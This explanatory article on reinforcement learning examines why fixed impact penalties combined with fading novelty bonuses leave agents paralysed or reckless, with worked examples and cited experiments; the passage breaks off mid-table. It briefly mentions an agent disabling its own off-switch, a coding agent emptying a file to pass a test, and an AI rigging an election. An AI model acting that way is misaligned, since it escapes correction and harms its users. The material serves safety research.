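# Weighting fading novelty bonuses against fixed impact penalties: why agents become paralysed or reckless

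## What are novelty bonuses and impact penalties?

Designers add novelty bonuses and impact penalties to a learning agent's reward. A novelty bonus gives the agent extra reward for reaching states it has rarely or never visited. An impact penalty reduces the reward according to how far the agent's actions move the world, or the agent's own options, from a reference point. The two come from separate lines of research, one on getting agents to explore and the other on stopping them from breaking things, and they often encourage opposite behaviour.

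Novelty bonuses and impact penalties both belong to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as its position in a maze or the picture on a game screen, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over the long run. Later rewards count for less, because a reward k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ before it is added to the sum, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth about 0.37. Training usually runs in episodes, which start afresh and end at a goal, a failure or a time limit. The task reward is what the designer specifies for doing the job, before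 any bonus or penalty.

### Novelty bonuses

An agent that starts out knowing nothing has to find its first reward by chance, which works when rewards are frequent but can fail completely when they are sparse. The usual example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of trap-filled rooms. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that even optimal play leaves hundreds of steps between rewards. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) report in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that most published agents averaged a score close to zero on the game. An agent that has never received a reward has no grounds for preferring one action to another, and pressing buttons at random will not produce hundreds of correct moves in a row.

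The simplest remedy is to count. The agent keeps a tally n of its visits to each state and receives, on top of the task reward, a bonus of

β/√n

where the bonus coefficient β sets how much novelty is worth. The first visit pays β, the 16th pays β/4 and the 100th pays β/10. The formula goes back to Strehl and Littman (2008), who counted visits to each pair of state and action. The square root has a reason behind it: the agent's statistical uncertainty about what an action does shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus stays in proportion to what remains to learn. A quicker fade loses something. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that an algorithm whose bonus never exceeds β/n cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because it explores too little.

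Plain counting works poorly on game screens because exactly the same picture rarely comes up twice. Bellemare and colleagues instead used pseudo-counts, which they calculated from a model that assigns a probability to each screen. If training on a screen once more raises its probability from ρ to ρ′, its pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). A large rise gives a small count, which indicates that the screen was new to the model. With a bonus based on these counts and no impact penalty, their agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

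Other bonuses reward prediction error instead of using counts. A neural network predicts well on inputs like those it trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so the size of its error can stand in for novelty. But if the network predicts the next screen, a television showing static stays unpredictable forever, and an agent can keep collecting the bonus by sitting in front of it. Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, avoids this "noisy-TV" problem by using two neural networks. The first, the target, has random, frozen weights and turns any screen into a list of numbers. The numbers are arbitrary, but the same screen always produces the same ones. The second network, the predictor, trains to reproduce them on the screens the agent meets, and the bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs.

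Burda and colleagues first tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on zeros mixed with a varying share of one other digit, and its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. They then tested agents without an impact penalty in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent with only this bonus consistently found more than half the rooms, and the best agent with both the bonus and the task reward often found 22 of the 24.

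Novelty is only a rough guide to what is worth finding out. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between an inspection and a display. The inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display dark, while the display keeps producing random digits and colours. With a count-based bonus and a horizon of at least 64 steps, every reward-maximising policy chooses the display over the inspection.

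Count-based and prediction-error bonuses both fade by construction, since each visit raises n and gives the predictor another training example. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* that this makes the reward non-stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state yields a smaller reward later in training. The decline can be fast, as in *PC-MLP* (2021), which used a bonus without an impact penalty. Its average bonus per step fell to near zero within the first few iterations on Mountain Car, a small benchmark in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. Burda and colleagues divide their bonus by a running estimate of its spread, which can slow the decline in the bonus the agent receives.

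The fade also depends on when the tally resets. A lifelong bonus (many papers write "global") measures novelty against everything the agent has encountered in training. An episodic bonus starts afresh in every episode, so a room the agent has entered ten thousand times earns the full bonus again in the next episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared the two on MultiRoom, a maze with lava for walls, where the agent earns task reward only at the goal. There was no impact penalty, and without any bonus the agents scored close to zero. Both bonuses counted the positions the agent had visited, and the experiments varied how many different maps it could encounter.

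| Maps in training | Mean reward, lifelong bonus | Mean reward, episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| No map repeats | 0.00 | 0.87 |

After the agent has visited a coordinate on a few maps, the lifelong bonus for that coordinate is almost zero, even if the doorway is there on the next map. The result reversed in a different maze, which had a single map with several corridors, most of them dead ends. There the lifelong bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic one 0.10. An episodic bonus can be as large for one corridor as for another in every episode, so the agent has no reason to switch, whereas a lifelong bonus fades in the first corridor and the agent moves on. The score also depends on what the bonus counts. When Henaff and colleagues counted the game's text messages instead of positions, the lifelong bonus scored 0.99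 on MultiRoom even though no map ever repeated.

Some agents combine episodic and lifelong bonuses. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) multiplied an episodic bonus by a lifelong factor between 1 and 5. The factor falls towards 1 as the world becomes familiar, but the episodic bonus never disappears, so it would keep steering the agent even after training. To address this, they trained a family of policies in one network, each with its own β, including one with β = 0 that pursues only the task reward. Other agents still use purely lifelong bonuses. In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026), which concerns agents that operate web applications, the agent gets no bonus in later episodes for code paths it has already explored.

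### Impact penalties

A task reward covers the task and almost nothing else. If a robot is rewarded for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path, the reward gives it no reason to go round the vase. Breaking the vase is a side effect, a change to the environment that the task did not require and the designer did not want. Designers cannot write every side effect into the reward. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), who built the *SafeLife 1.0* test environment, observe that there tend to be many more than anyone can enumerate.

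Coding agents now provide more modern examples. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave frontier agents 150 coding tasks, each with one automatic test for success and another for a particular harm. In one task, the user wanted a script that appended the contents of one file to another and could run repeatedly without adding the same lines again. The agent met the requirement by emptying the source file. On average, the agents completed 95% of tasks, but only 37% without the designated harm. The benchmark includes only tasks on which weaker agents had already caused the harm, so the 37% is not an estimate for everyday use. The results do show that passing a task's test can reveal little about what happened to the rest of the file system.

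An impact penalty tries to cover the unlisted harms wholesale. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that fits most proposals:

reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far apart two states are, the baseline is the state the designer compares against, and the penalty coefficient λ sets the penalty per unit of deviation. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts the vase with an omelette. Breaking eggs is also irreversible, so a rule against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however much the designer wanted one. With a suitable λ, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the robot saves by walking through the vase, but not the reward for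 the omelette.

Choosing a baseline is awkward. Lindner and colleagues discuss a household robot that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase in the hall. Suppose also that a resident eats the dinner on the kitchen table in the meantime.

With a starting-state baseline, the designer compares the house with its state when the robot began. If the resident eats dinner, that counts as a deviation even though the robot didn't cause it, so the robot can reduce its penalty by taking the resident's plate away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

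An inaction baseline is the state the house would now be in if the robot had never acted. The resident would have eaten anyway, so the dinner adds no penalty. The groceries, however, count as a deviation for as long as they stay in the fridge. Once the robot has collected its reward for bringing them home, it can reduce its penalty by taking them out again, which is called offsetting. The same incentive can also be useful, because it encourages the robot to close the door.

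*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise-inaction baseline, which compares the house after the robot's latest action with how it would be if the robot had instead taken the no-op, the action of doing nothing. The robot is penalised once for each change, when it makes it, and undoing the change does not reduce the penalty. It therefore leaves the groceries in the fridge but, unfortunately, also leaves the door open. To catch delayed effects such as the falling vase, the designer has to simulate what follows both the action and the no-op, with the robot idle in each case. The penalty for the vase then applies as soon as the robot opens the door, and closing the door afterwards does not remove it.

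Under this last baseline, the penalty for doing nothing is zero, even though doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. Wainwright and Eckersley imagine an agent driving a car, where the option rated least disruptive is to take its hands off the wheel.

The deviation measure d should also reflect how much irreversible damage the agent does. If d only records whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, smashing one vase carries the same penalty as smashing a hundred, because the agent can't return in either case. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, compares how easily the agent could reach each possible state from the current state and from the baseline, then averages the losses, ignoring any gains. Smashing a hundred vases carries a larger penalty than smashing one because it puts more states out of reach.

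Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, asks about goals where relative reachability asks about states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a) for each: the most discounted reward of kind i that it could collect by taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Writing ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

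penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 4 to the agent after a no-op. An action that leaves them at 10 and 1 carries a penalty of 3. An action that leaves them at 12 and 4 carries a penalty of 2, even though it makes the agent more capable. Turner and colleagues deliberately count gains as well as losses, because an agent that disables its own off-switch keeps the power to pursue many goals, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise this. In practice, they also rescale the sum before applying λ.

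### The two terms together

A designer who wants both terms writes

total reward = task reward + β × novelty − λ × impact

or, with a count-based bonus and the AUP penalty,

R(s, a) = r(s, a) + β/√n − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where r is the task reward. The middle term shrinks as n grows, while the last has no such counter in it. Usually β and λ are both constants, and λ is hard to choose even without a bonus in the sum. The letters vary between papers: Krakovna and colleagues write β for the penalty coefficient, and Schäfer and colleagues write λ for the bonus coefficient.

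Getting the balance wrong makes an agent either paralysed or reckless. A paralysed agent does nothing, or nothing useful, because the penalty for acting seems to outweigh the reward. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) describes this in SafeLife, where the agent works on a grid among fragile patterns. Among agents trained with a penalty and no novelty bonus, those with few side effects and low scores had taken no significant actions. *RLVP* (2026) reports a more extreme case, which it calls the "inaction trap". When a penalty was the only training signal, with no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero in every repetition.

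An agent is reckless when it causes side effects because reward or novelty outweighs the penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley use the word in roughly this sense for agents that wreck the neutral patterns around their goal. The agents they trained on task reward alone did the task well but caused large side effects.

The need for both terms is clearest when reward is sparse and the agent's surroundings are fragile. Without a bonus, the agent may never discover what earns reward. With a bonus but no penalty, it can be rewarded for causing damage. A room with a smashed vase is a state the agent has not encountered before, so the first smash earns the full bonus, β. One well-known method, RIDE (short for "rewarding impact-driven exploration"), scales its bonus by how much the agent's action changed its surroundings, which is close to an impact penalty with the sign reversed.

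A similar problem occurs in language models. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) added a random-network-distillation bonus directly to the reward of a model training on mathematics, with no impact penalty. The model's answers became more varied, but its scores on general-knowledge benchmarks dropped. The reward covered only mathematics, so it did not reflect this loss. An impact penalty as defined here would not have captured it either, because the damage was to the model, not its environment. The reason for adding a further term is still the same, which is to account for harm that the reward leaves out.

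### Harm during training and harm afterwards

An agent can cause side effects both during and after training. During training, it tries actions whose results it cannot predict, and some of them break things. Afterwards, its learned policy may go on breaking things because that way of doing the job earns the most reward. Researchers call the first problem safe exploration. Most work on impact penalties is about the second. Lindner and colleagues restrict the term "side effect" to effects that would remain if an oracle supplied the optimal policy for the given reward, and Turner and colleagues say they are concerned with the optimal policy's consequences.

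Turner and colleagues trained their AUP learner, which had a penalty and no novelty bonus, for 6,000 episodes. It acted at random for the first 4,000. For the other 2,000 it took the action it currently rated best, with a random move one time in five. They then evaluated the final policy without the random moves, so any crates the agent knocked over during training would not count in the results. Exploration research uses a similar split between training and evaluation. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that agents typically train on task reward plus a bonus, but the agents' reported performance is the task reward alone.

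The timing matters more than usual for an agent with both terms. A lifelong bonus is largest early on, so any recklessness it causes will happen mostly during training, where a test of the finished policy cannot detect it. This hardly matters in a simulator, because the designer resets the grid, but a robot in a real kitchen or a coding agent on a live server has no reset. An episodic bonus is as large in the last episode as in the first, and unless the designer removes it, as *Never Give Up* does with its β = 0 policy, the finished agent will still look for novelty after deployment.

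## Why can one penalty coefficient fail to suit the whole of training?

An agent avoids an action when λ times the action's impact exceeds the reward it expects from the action. That expected reward changes during training because the novelty bonus shrinks and the agent's estimate of the task reward improves. A constant λ can therefore suit one stage of training and fail at another.

### The workable range

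Suppose an agent compares an action with the no-op, which earns nothing and carries no penalty. Let v be the action's task value, meaning the task reward the agent currently expects from it, and let d be its impact. On its nth use the action also earns a bonus of β/√n. The agent prefers it to the no-op when

v + β/√n − λd > 0

or, rearranged, when

λ < (v + β/√n) / d

The right-hand side is the action's break-even coefficient. If λ is higher than that, the agent does not take the action. A designer wants λ to fall in the workable range, which lies below the break-even coefficient of the useful action and above that of the harmful one. This range exists only if the useful action yields more reward per unit of impact than the harmful one, though the harmful action can still yield more reward in total.

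The closest published precedent is *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (2020) by TurnTrout, the pen name of Alexander Turner, who co-wrote *Conservative Agency*. It has an impact penalty and no novelty bonus, and it uses R = 1/λ, so a larger R means a bolder agent. If R is small enough, doing nothing is the best plan. As R rises, plans with more impact become optimal one after another, until the agent picks the plan with the highest utility. TurnTrout wants a buffer between the R at which reasonable plans appear and the R at which a catastrophic plan could first win. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in utility. Then the R for catastrophe is at least three times the R for a reasonable plan. The proof assumes fixed utilities, and a fading bonus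 would violate that assumption.

An experiment with an impact penalty and no novelty bonus shows that a penalty coefficient can be too high. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained AUP agents in SafeLife with final penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. At 0.1, the agent earned 98% as much task reward as an agent trained without the penalty and caused just over half as many side effects. At 0.5 it became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving.

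### When the bonus fades

The agent now also receives a bonus with β = 4. A useful action has task value 1 and impact 1. A harmful action, perhaps a shortcut through the vase, has task value 1.2 and impact 4. These numbers are invented for illustration, and the agent already knows both task values. Each action earns a separate bonus based on its own visit count.

| Useful action | Harmful action | Useful action pays if λ is below | Harmful action pays if λ is below | Workable range |
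|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 to 5 |
| Familiar | Familiar | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Familiar | New | 1 | 1.3 | None |

No fixed λ works in both of the first two rows because their ranges don't overlap, even though the upper limit in each row is more than three times the lower one.

With λ = 2, the harmful action would earn 5.2 on its first use but incur a penalty of 8, so the agent avoids it. The useful action first earns 5 and incurs a penalty of 2, so the agent takes it. Its bonus shrinks with each use and is 4/√16 = 1 on the 16th, when the action earns only 2 and the penalty cancels it. From then on the action yields no net reward, and an agent that was both safe and productive becomes paralysed.

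At λ = 0.8, the useful action always has a positive net reward, because its task value alone exceeds its penalty. The harmful action has a penalty of 3.2. Its reward before the penalty is 5.2 the first time, about 4.0 the second and about 3.5 the third, so its net reward is positive all three times. The fourth time, the reward only equals the penalty. A designer who tested the finished agent would find nothing wrong with λ = 0.8, although the agent had smashed three vases during training.

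The last row of the table is harder to handle because a count-based bonus for causing harm fades only if the agent causes the harm. At λ = 2 the agent never touches the vase, so the bonus for smashing it stays at 4 throughout training. Meanwhile, the useful action becomes familiar. By its 178th use, its break-even coefficient has dropped below 1.3, and no λ will then permit the useful action while ruling out the harmful one. If the designer lowers λ to 0.8 at that point, the agent resumes the useful action but also smashes its three vases, though later. To prevent this, the designer has to reduce the bonus without relying on the agent to cause the harm, for example by lowering β. A prediction-error bonus might also shrink by itself if the smashed vase looked enough like things the predictor had already trained on.

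So far the agent has compared each action only with doing nothing, as it would if the two opportunities came up in different places. The threshold changes if it has to choose between them. TurnTrout proves that the plan with more utility and more impact wins when R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility, which means the harmful action wins when λ is below its extra utility divided by its extra impact. While both actions are equally familiar, their bonuses are equal and this threshold is 0.2/3, or about 0.07, so a fixed λ of 0.5 is safe at both stages. But at λ = 0.5 the agent picks the useful action twice, which shrinks that action's bonus. By the third choice, the untried harmful action comes out ahead, at 3.2 against about 2.8.

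With an episodic bonus and λ = 0.8, the agent can gain net reward from three harmful actions in every episode. At λ = 2, it resumes the useful action at the start of each episode and stops once that action has lost its novelty.

How fast a lifelong bonus fades also matters. Schäfer and colleagues tested this in agents that had a novelty bonus and tiny penalties for moving but no impact penalty. They varied how much each visit added to the count, from 0.01 to 100. Bonuses that faded slowly disrupted training, and those that faded quickly did too little for exploration. They also varied β over the same range and found that even small changes could decide whether an agent learned anything. In an agent with an impact penalty, changing either setting would shift the workable range of λ, so retuning the bonus would mean retuning λ too.

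Finding a workable λ is difficult even if the range of workable values doesn't change. A common method is to start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does the job. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that a designer could lower λ a million times while the agent still does nothing, then skip the safe range on the next step and make the agent dangerous. In the table's familiar stage, if the designer lowers λ from 5 in steps of 1, the useful action only breaks even at λ = 1, and at λ = 0 the harmful one yields a net gain. Halving λ each time would reach 0.625, which is inside the safe range.

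Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that the safe range may be unstable, and that designers may not notice when they have left it, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't. A fading bonus is one source of instability, so a λ that works in an early test may fail later even though no one has changed it.

### When the learned value grows

The failures can also come in the opposite order. The agent in the example above started with correct estimates of what each action was worth, but an agent with a sparse task reward usually doesn't. Its estimates often start at 0 and stay there until it first reaches the reward.

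Suppose the bonus is negligible and all task values start at 0. Both break-even coefficients are then 0, so any λ above 0 makes every action with an impact look worse than the no-op, and the agent freezes before it has found out what reward acting could bring. If it escapes, perhaps through random moves, it may learn that the useful action is worth 2 and the harmful one 6. With impacts of 1 and 4 as before, the break-even coefficients are now 2 and 1.5, so λ has to lie between 1.5 and 2 for the agent to take the useful action and avoid the harmful one.

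At λ = 0.8, this agent is inert early in training. If it does start acting, it becomes reckless, because the harmful action earns 6 and incurs a penalty of 3.2. The harmful action therefore nets 2.8, while the useful one nets 1.2, so the agent prefers the harmful action when it has to choose between them. Raising λ to 1.8 would suit the experienced agent, but it would more than double the penalty on early exploration.

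The early freeze also occurs in experiments without an impact penalty, when some other penalty discourages the agent from acting. One version of the Mountain Car benchmark penalises the agent for using the engine. The OpenAI Gym wiki page *MountainCarContinuous v0* warns that an agent that doesn't reach the target soon enough learns that "it is better not to move". In the current version, according to Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car Continuous* documentation, each step subtracts 0.1 times the square of the engine force from the reward, and reaching the goal adds 100. Full force for all 999 steps of an episode would subtract 99.9, so even the most wasteful successful drive scores slightly more than staying still. But an agent that has never reached the goal has received only penalties, so it has no evidence that moving is worthwhile.

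In *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021), an agent received a reward of 400 for reaching a goal, a penalty of 20 for dying and nothing otherwise. At first it explored and died, but it later came to prefer taking no action, so its rewards settled at zero.

Schäfer and colleagues built a corridor in which moving right or standing still costs 0.01 and moving left is free. The agent starts at the left end and the goal is to the right. Without a bonus, agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard learning algorithm, averaged exactly 0.00 in all six versions of the corridor, the score an agent gets by pushing against the left-hand wall. A different algorithm without a bonus averaged 0.67 in the shortest corridor, so the freeze also depends on how the agent learns. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction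 Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, report that a small avoidable cost on exploratory steps froze every agent in a maze.

These costs are simpler than an impact penalty, but they enter the sum in the same way. The experiments support only the first half of the sequence. The second half rests on the arithmetic, because none of the experiments shows an agent that froze under an impact penalty, escaped and then became reckless under the same λ.

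Freezing also requires an action that escapes the penalty. If waiting is penalised as much as any other step, the agent gains nothing by standing still. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes an earlier result about agents whose value estimates start at zero. If the only reward is +1 at the goal, the time to learn can grow exponentially with the number of states. If every step is penalised instead, learning takes at most a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Each action the agent has tried looks worse than those it hasn't, so it turns to untried actions. An AUP penalty has the opposite effect because it exempts the no-op.

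The late recklessness depends on how much the agent can gain from harm. If the harmful action's value rose further, from 6 to 8, its break-even coefficient would reach 2 and the range would close. Partly for this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein want to cap the task reward at a level that an agent can get close to without much difficulty. Without a cap, a sufficiently capable agent might find a harmful plan whose reward outweighed any penalty.

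### Which failure comes first

The order depends on whether the apparent pay for acting falls or rises during training.

| | Reckless, then paralysed | Paralysed, then reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Task values at the start | Roughly correct | Near zero |
| Novelty bonus at the start | Large compared with the task value | Negligible |
| Main change in training | The bonus fades | Learned task values grow |
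| Workable range moves | Down | Up |
| Suitable change to λ | Lower it | Raise it |

The left-hand column would fit an agent that already knows its task, perhaps from earlier training, and then receives a large lifelong bonus in a new building. The right-hand column fits an agent that starts from nothing, has a sparse reward and faces the full penalty from its first step. In either case, a fixed λ does not necessarily cause both failures. In the fading example, λ = 2 is safe early but paralyses the agent late in training, while λ = 0.8 makes the agent reckless early but works fine late.

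The remedies are opposites, so a designer who misjudges the order makes things worse. Raising λ as the bonus fades would bring paralysis sooner, while lowering it as learned values grow would make the harmful action even more rewarding. Both approaches have precedents in work without a novelty bonus. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli raised λ during training, and the Alignment Forum post *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* suggests phasing out an impact penalty as an AI gathers evidence about human values. As described above, lowering λ also doesn't prevent harmful actions whose novelty bonus is still intact.

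Many agents would start with both a large bonus and poor value estimates, so the bonus would fade while the estimates improved. Suppose β = 4, λ = 0.8 and both task values start at 0. Novelty alone outweighs the penalty for the first use of the harmful action and the first 24 uses of the useful one. If the agent hasn't found the task reward by the 25th use, it freezes. If it has, and the values then grow to 2 and 6, the harmful action becomes worthwhile to the agent again. The same λ can therefore make an agent reckless, then put it at risk of paralysis, then make it reckless again, and neither steadily raising nor steadily lowering λ would suit it.

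### What the one-step model leaves out

Real tasks take many steps, and discounting affects their penalties and rewards unequally. For reinforcement learning, TurnTrout suggests replacing utility with a whole policy's discounted reward, and impact with its total discounted penalty. Suppose the useful action consists of 100 small steps, each with an impact of 0.01, followed by a reward of 1. Without discounting, its break-even coefficient is still 1. At γ = 0.99, the reward is worth only 0.37 at the start, while the impacts, most of which come sooner, add up to 0.63, so the break-even coefficient drops to 0.58. If the harmful action is rewarded immediately, its break-even coefficient stays at 0.3, and the range of coefficients that block it but allow the useful action shrinks from 0.3–1 to 0.3–0.58. Discounting therefore favours quick, damaging routes over slow, careful ones. Novelty bonuses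 can do the same if a harmful action, such as breaking down a door, leads to a series of new rooms, each with its own bonus.

Agents also respond late, since they learn from past rewards and the bonus keeps shrinking. Suppose an agent first estimates an action's total reward as 0, then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. At λ = 0.8, once it has tried the harmful action, it takes it nine times in all before stopping, although only the first three gave a positive total reward. At λ = 2, it takes the useful action 27 times before giving up, compared with 15 in the simple model. Slow learning therefore prolongs recklessness and delays paralysis. Noise in the estimates makes the thresholds even less exact, and random exploration makes even a paralysed agent act sometimes.

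The model also assumes that the penalty is accurate from the first step. But an AUP agent calculates its penalty from auxiliary values that it has to learn. If its estimates of those values all start at 0, every action looks as good as the no-op for every auxiliary goal, so the penalty is also 0. An untrained AUP agent might therefore be reckless where the model predicts a freeze. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli avoided this by training the auxiliary values for a million steps before turning on the penalty.

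Delayed effects cause errors in both directions. If the designer's simulation ends before the consequences of the harmful action appear, its impact might be measured as 1 instead of 4. Its break-even coefficient without a bonus would then be 1.2, above the useful action's 1, so no λ would deter the harmful action and still allow the useful one. Lindner and colleagues point out the opposite error, which comes from simulating an agent that does nothing after its current action. A robot that jumps could not prepare its landing in the simulation, so a safe jump would look like a crash. If that raised the useful action's apparent impact from 1 to 4, its break-even coefficient would be 0.25, below the harmful action's 0.3, and again no λ would work.

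### Chaotic environments

Lindner and colleagues argue that there may be no good λ even if the reward never changes. Their argument concerns only impact penalties in chaotic environments, where tiny differences grow into large ones. For example, if a robot moves its arm, the moving air may change the weather some weeks later, compared with the no-op. A penalty based on a detailed comparison of the two outcomes will be large after almost any action, so the agent does nothing at most values of λ. If the designer lowers λ far enough for the agent to act, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage.

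The earlier example, without its bonus, shows how this happens. Suppose chaos adds the same deviation, c, to every action except the no-op. The useful action's break-even coefficient becomes 1/(1 + c), and the harmful one's becomes 1.2/(4 + c). The two are equal at c = 14. Beyond that, the harmful action has the higher coefficient, so no λ can discourage it without also discouraging the useful one. The real difference in impact is still 3, but it is now small compared with the deviation both actions share. This happens only because the harmful action is worth more than the useful one. If it were worth only 0.8, some range of λ would work at any c, though the range would become extremely narrow as c grew.

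Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving, which an agent needs for most tasks, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. If an environment reacts violently to atypical actions, the agent has good reason to avoid them and can still do its work. Sensitivity becomes a problem when ordinary movement has large and unpredictable consequences.

Better prediction makes this problem worse. An agent with a crude model of the world can't trace how moving its arm affects next month's weather, so its penalty doesn't include that effect. An agent with a powerful physics engine might trace much more of the effect and be penalised for it. Limiting the agent's foresight would be a poor solution, because it needs foresight to avoid real side effects.

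One alternative is to describe the world using large-scale quantities instead of the positions of atoms. Lindner and colleagues object that chaos can affect these quantities too, since a storm is a large-scale event. They prefer another suggestion from Armstrong and Levinstein, to compare probabilities instead of single histories. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of that, votes for the candidate who wins. The AI changed the result, but nobody could have predicted how the breakfast would affect it. A penalty based on the predicted probability of each result would therefore stay small, but it would be large if the AI set out to rig the election, because the probabilities would shift. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty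 that implemented this idea.

Probabilities don't solve the whole problem, because an AI can foresee some large effects perfectly well. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that if a powerful AI did anything noticeable, people might report and discuss it, and it could influence economic policy or the future of AI research. Every useful action would then have a large impact, so the AI would have to choose between doing nothing and changing a great deal. A similar difficulty arises in Lindner and colleagues' example of a chemical plant, where the penalty depends on the mass of waste. A reaction that produces a little toxic waste gets a smaller penalty than one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and changing λ can't correct that ranking.

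SafeLife provides some evidence against the broadest version of the argument. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, where small disturbances can spread chaotically, and the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by coming close. In its hardest task, where cells also appeared at random, Turner and colleagues found that an agent with the AUP penalty and no novelty bonus earned 111% of the task reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent without the penalty. An agent whose penalty counted the cells that differed from the starting state usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. So the choice of impact measure can matter more than the chaos. AUP does not penalise a disturbance that leaves the agent's auxiliary goals equally attainable, whereas a cell count includes every change. But the AUP agent used a learned estimate for a single auxiliary goal and had no detailed model of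 how the patterns would develop, so the experiment did not test the highly predictive agents that most worry Lindner and colleagues.

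## Can a novelty bonus free an agent that a penalty has frozen?

A novelty bonus can free a frozen agent, at least when a small penalty for exploring froze it. The most direct evidence is an August 2026 study by Malegaonkar and colleagues, who used such a penalty to stop every agent in a maze and then got most of them working again with a bonus. It is less clear why the bonus worked, and the penalty was for exploring, not for impact.

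### The invisible path

In the maze, MysteryPath, the agent has to walk from a fixed starting square to a visible goal along a path it can't see. If it steps off the path, it falls and goes back to the start, but the path stays the same until the episode ends. Each episode has a new path, so the agent has to find the safe squares by trial and error and remember them. An episode lasts at most 128 steps. Reaching the goal earns a task reward of 1. In the version with a penalty, every step off the path also subtracts 1/128, or about 0.008, from the reward.

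Malegaonkar and colleagues chose a penalty that leaves the best policy unchanged, because an agent that stays on the path never incurs it. Only an agent that already knows the path can avoid every fall, but the penalty is also small for an agent that has to search. An agent that never leaves safe ground gets 0, while the best trained agents reached the goal about 60% of the time and lost 0.055 per episode from about seven falls.

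The experiment used six neural networks, which differ in how they store information about earlier observations. GRU and LSTM are long-established recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from one step to the next. RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 are newer designs that update their summaries in other ways, and the sixth network has no memory. Each combination of network, reward and bonus ran for 20 million steps with each of ten random seeds.

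Both bonuses, E3B and NovelD, used β = 0.03. E3B is episodic. It represents each observation as a list of features and gives a larger bonus when those features differ more from earlier ones in the episode. After the same observation has appeared n times, its bonus has shrunk to roughly 1/n, and it resets at the next episode. NovelD is a hybrid. It measures lifelong novelty by random network distillation and rewards moves to less familiar states, but only on the first visit to each state in an episode.

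The table shows the share of test episodes in which the agent reached the goal, averaged over the last fifth of the tests.

| Network | No charge, no bonus | Charge, no bonus | Charge and E3B | Charge and NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
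| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

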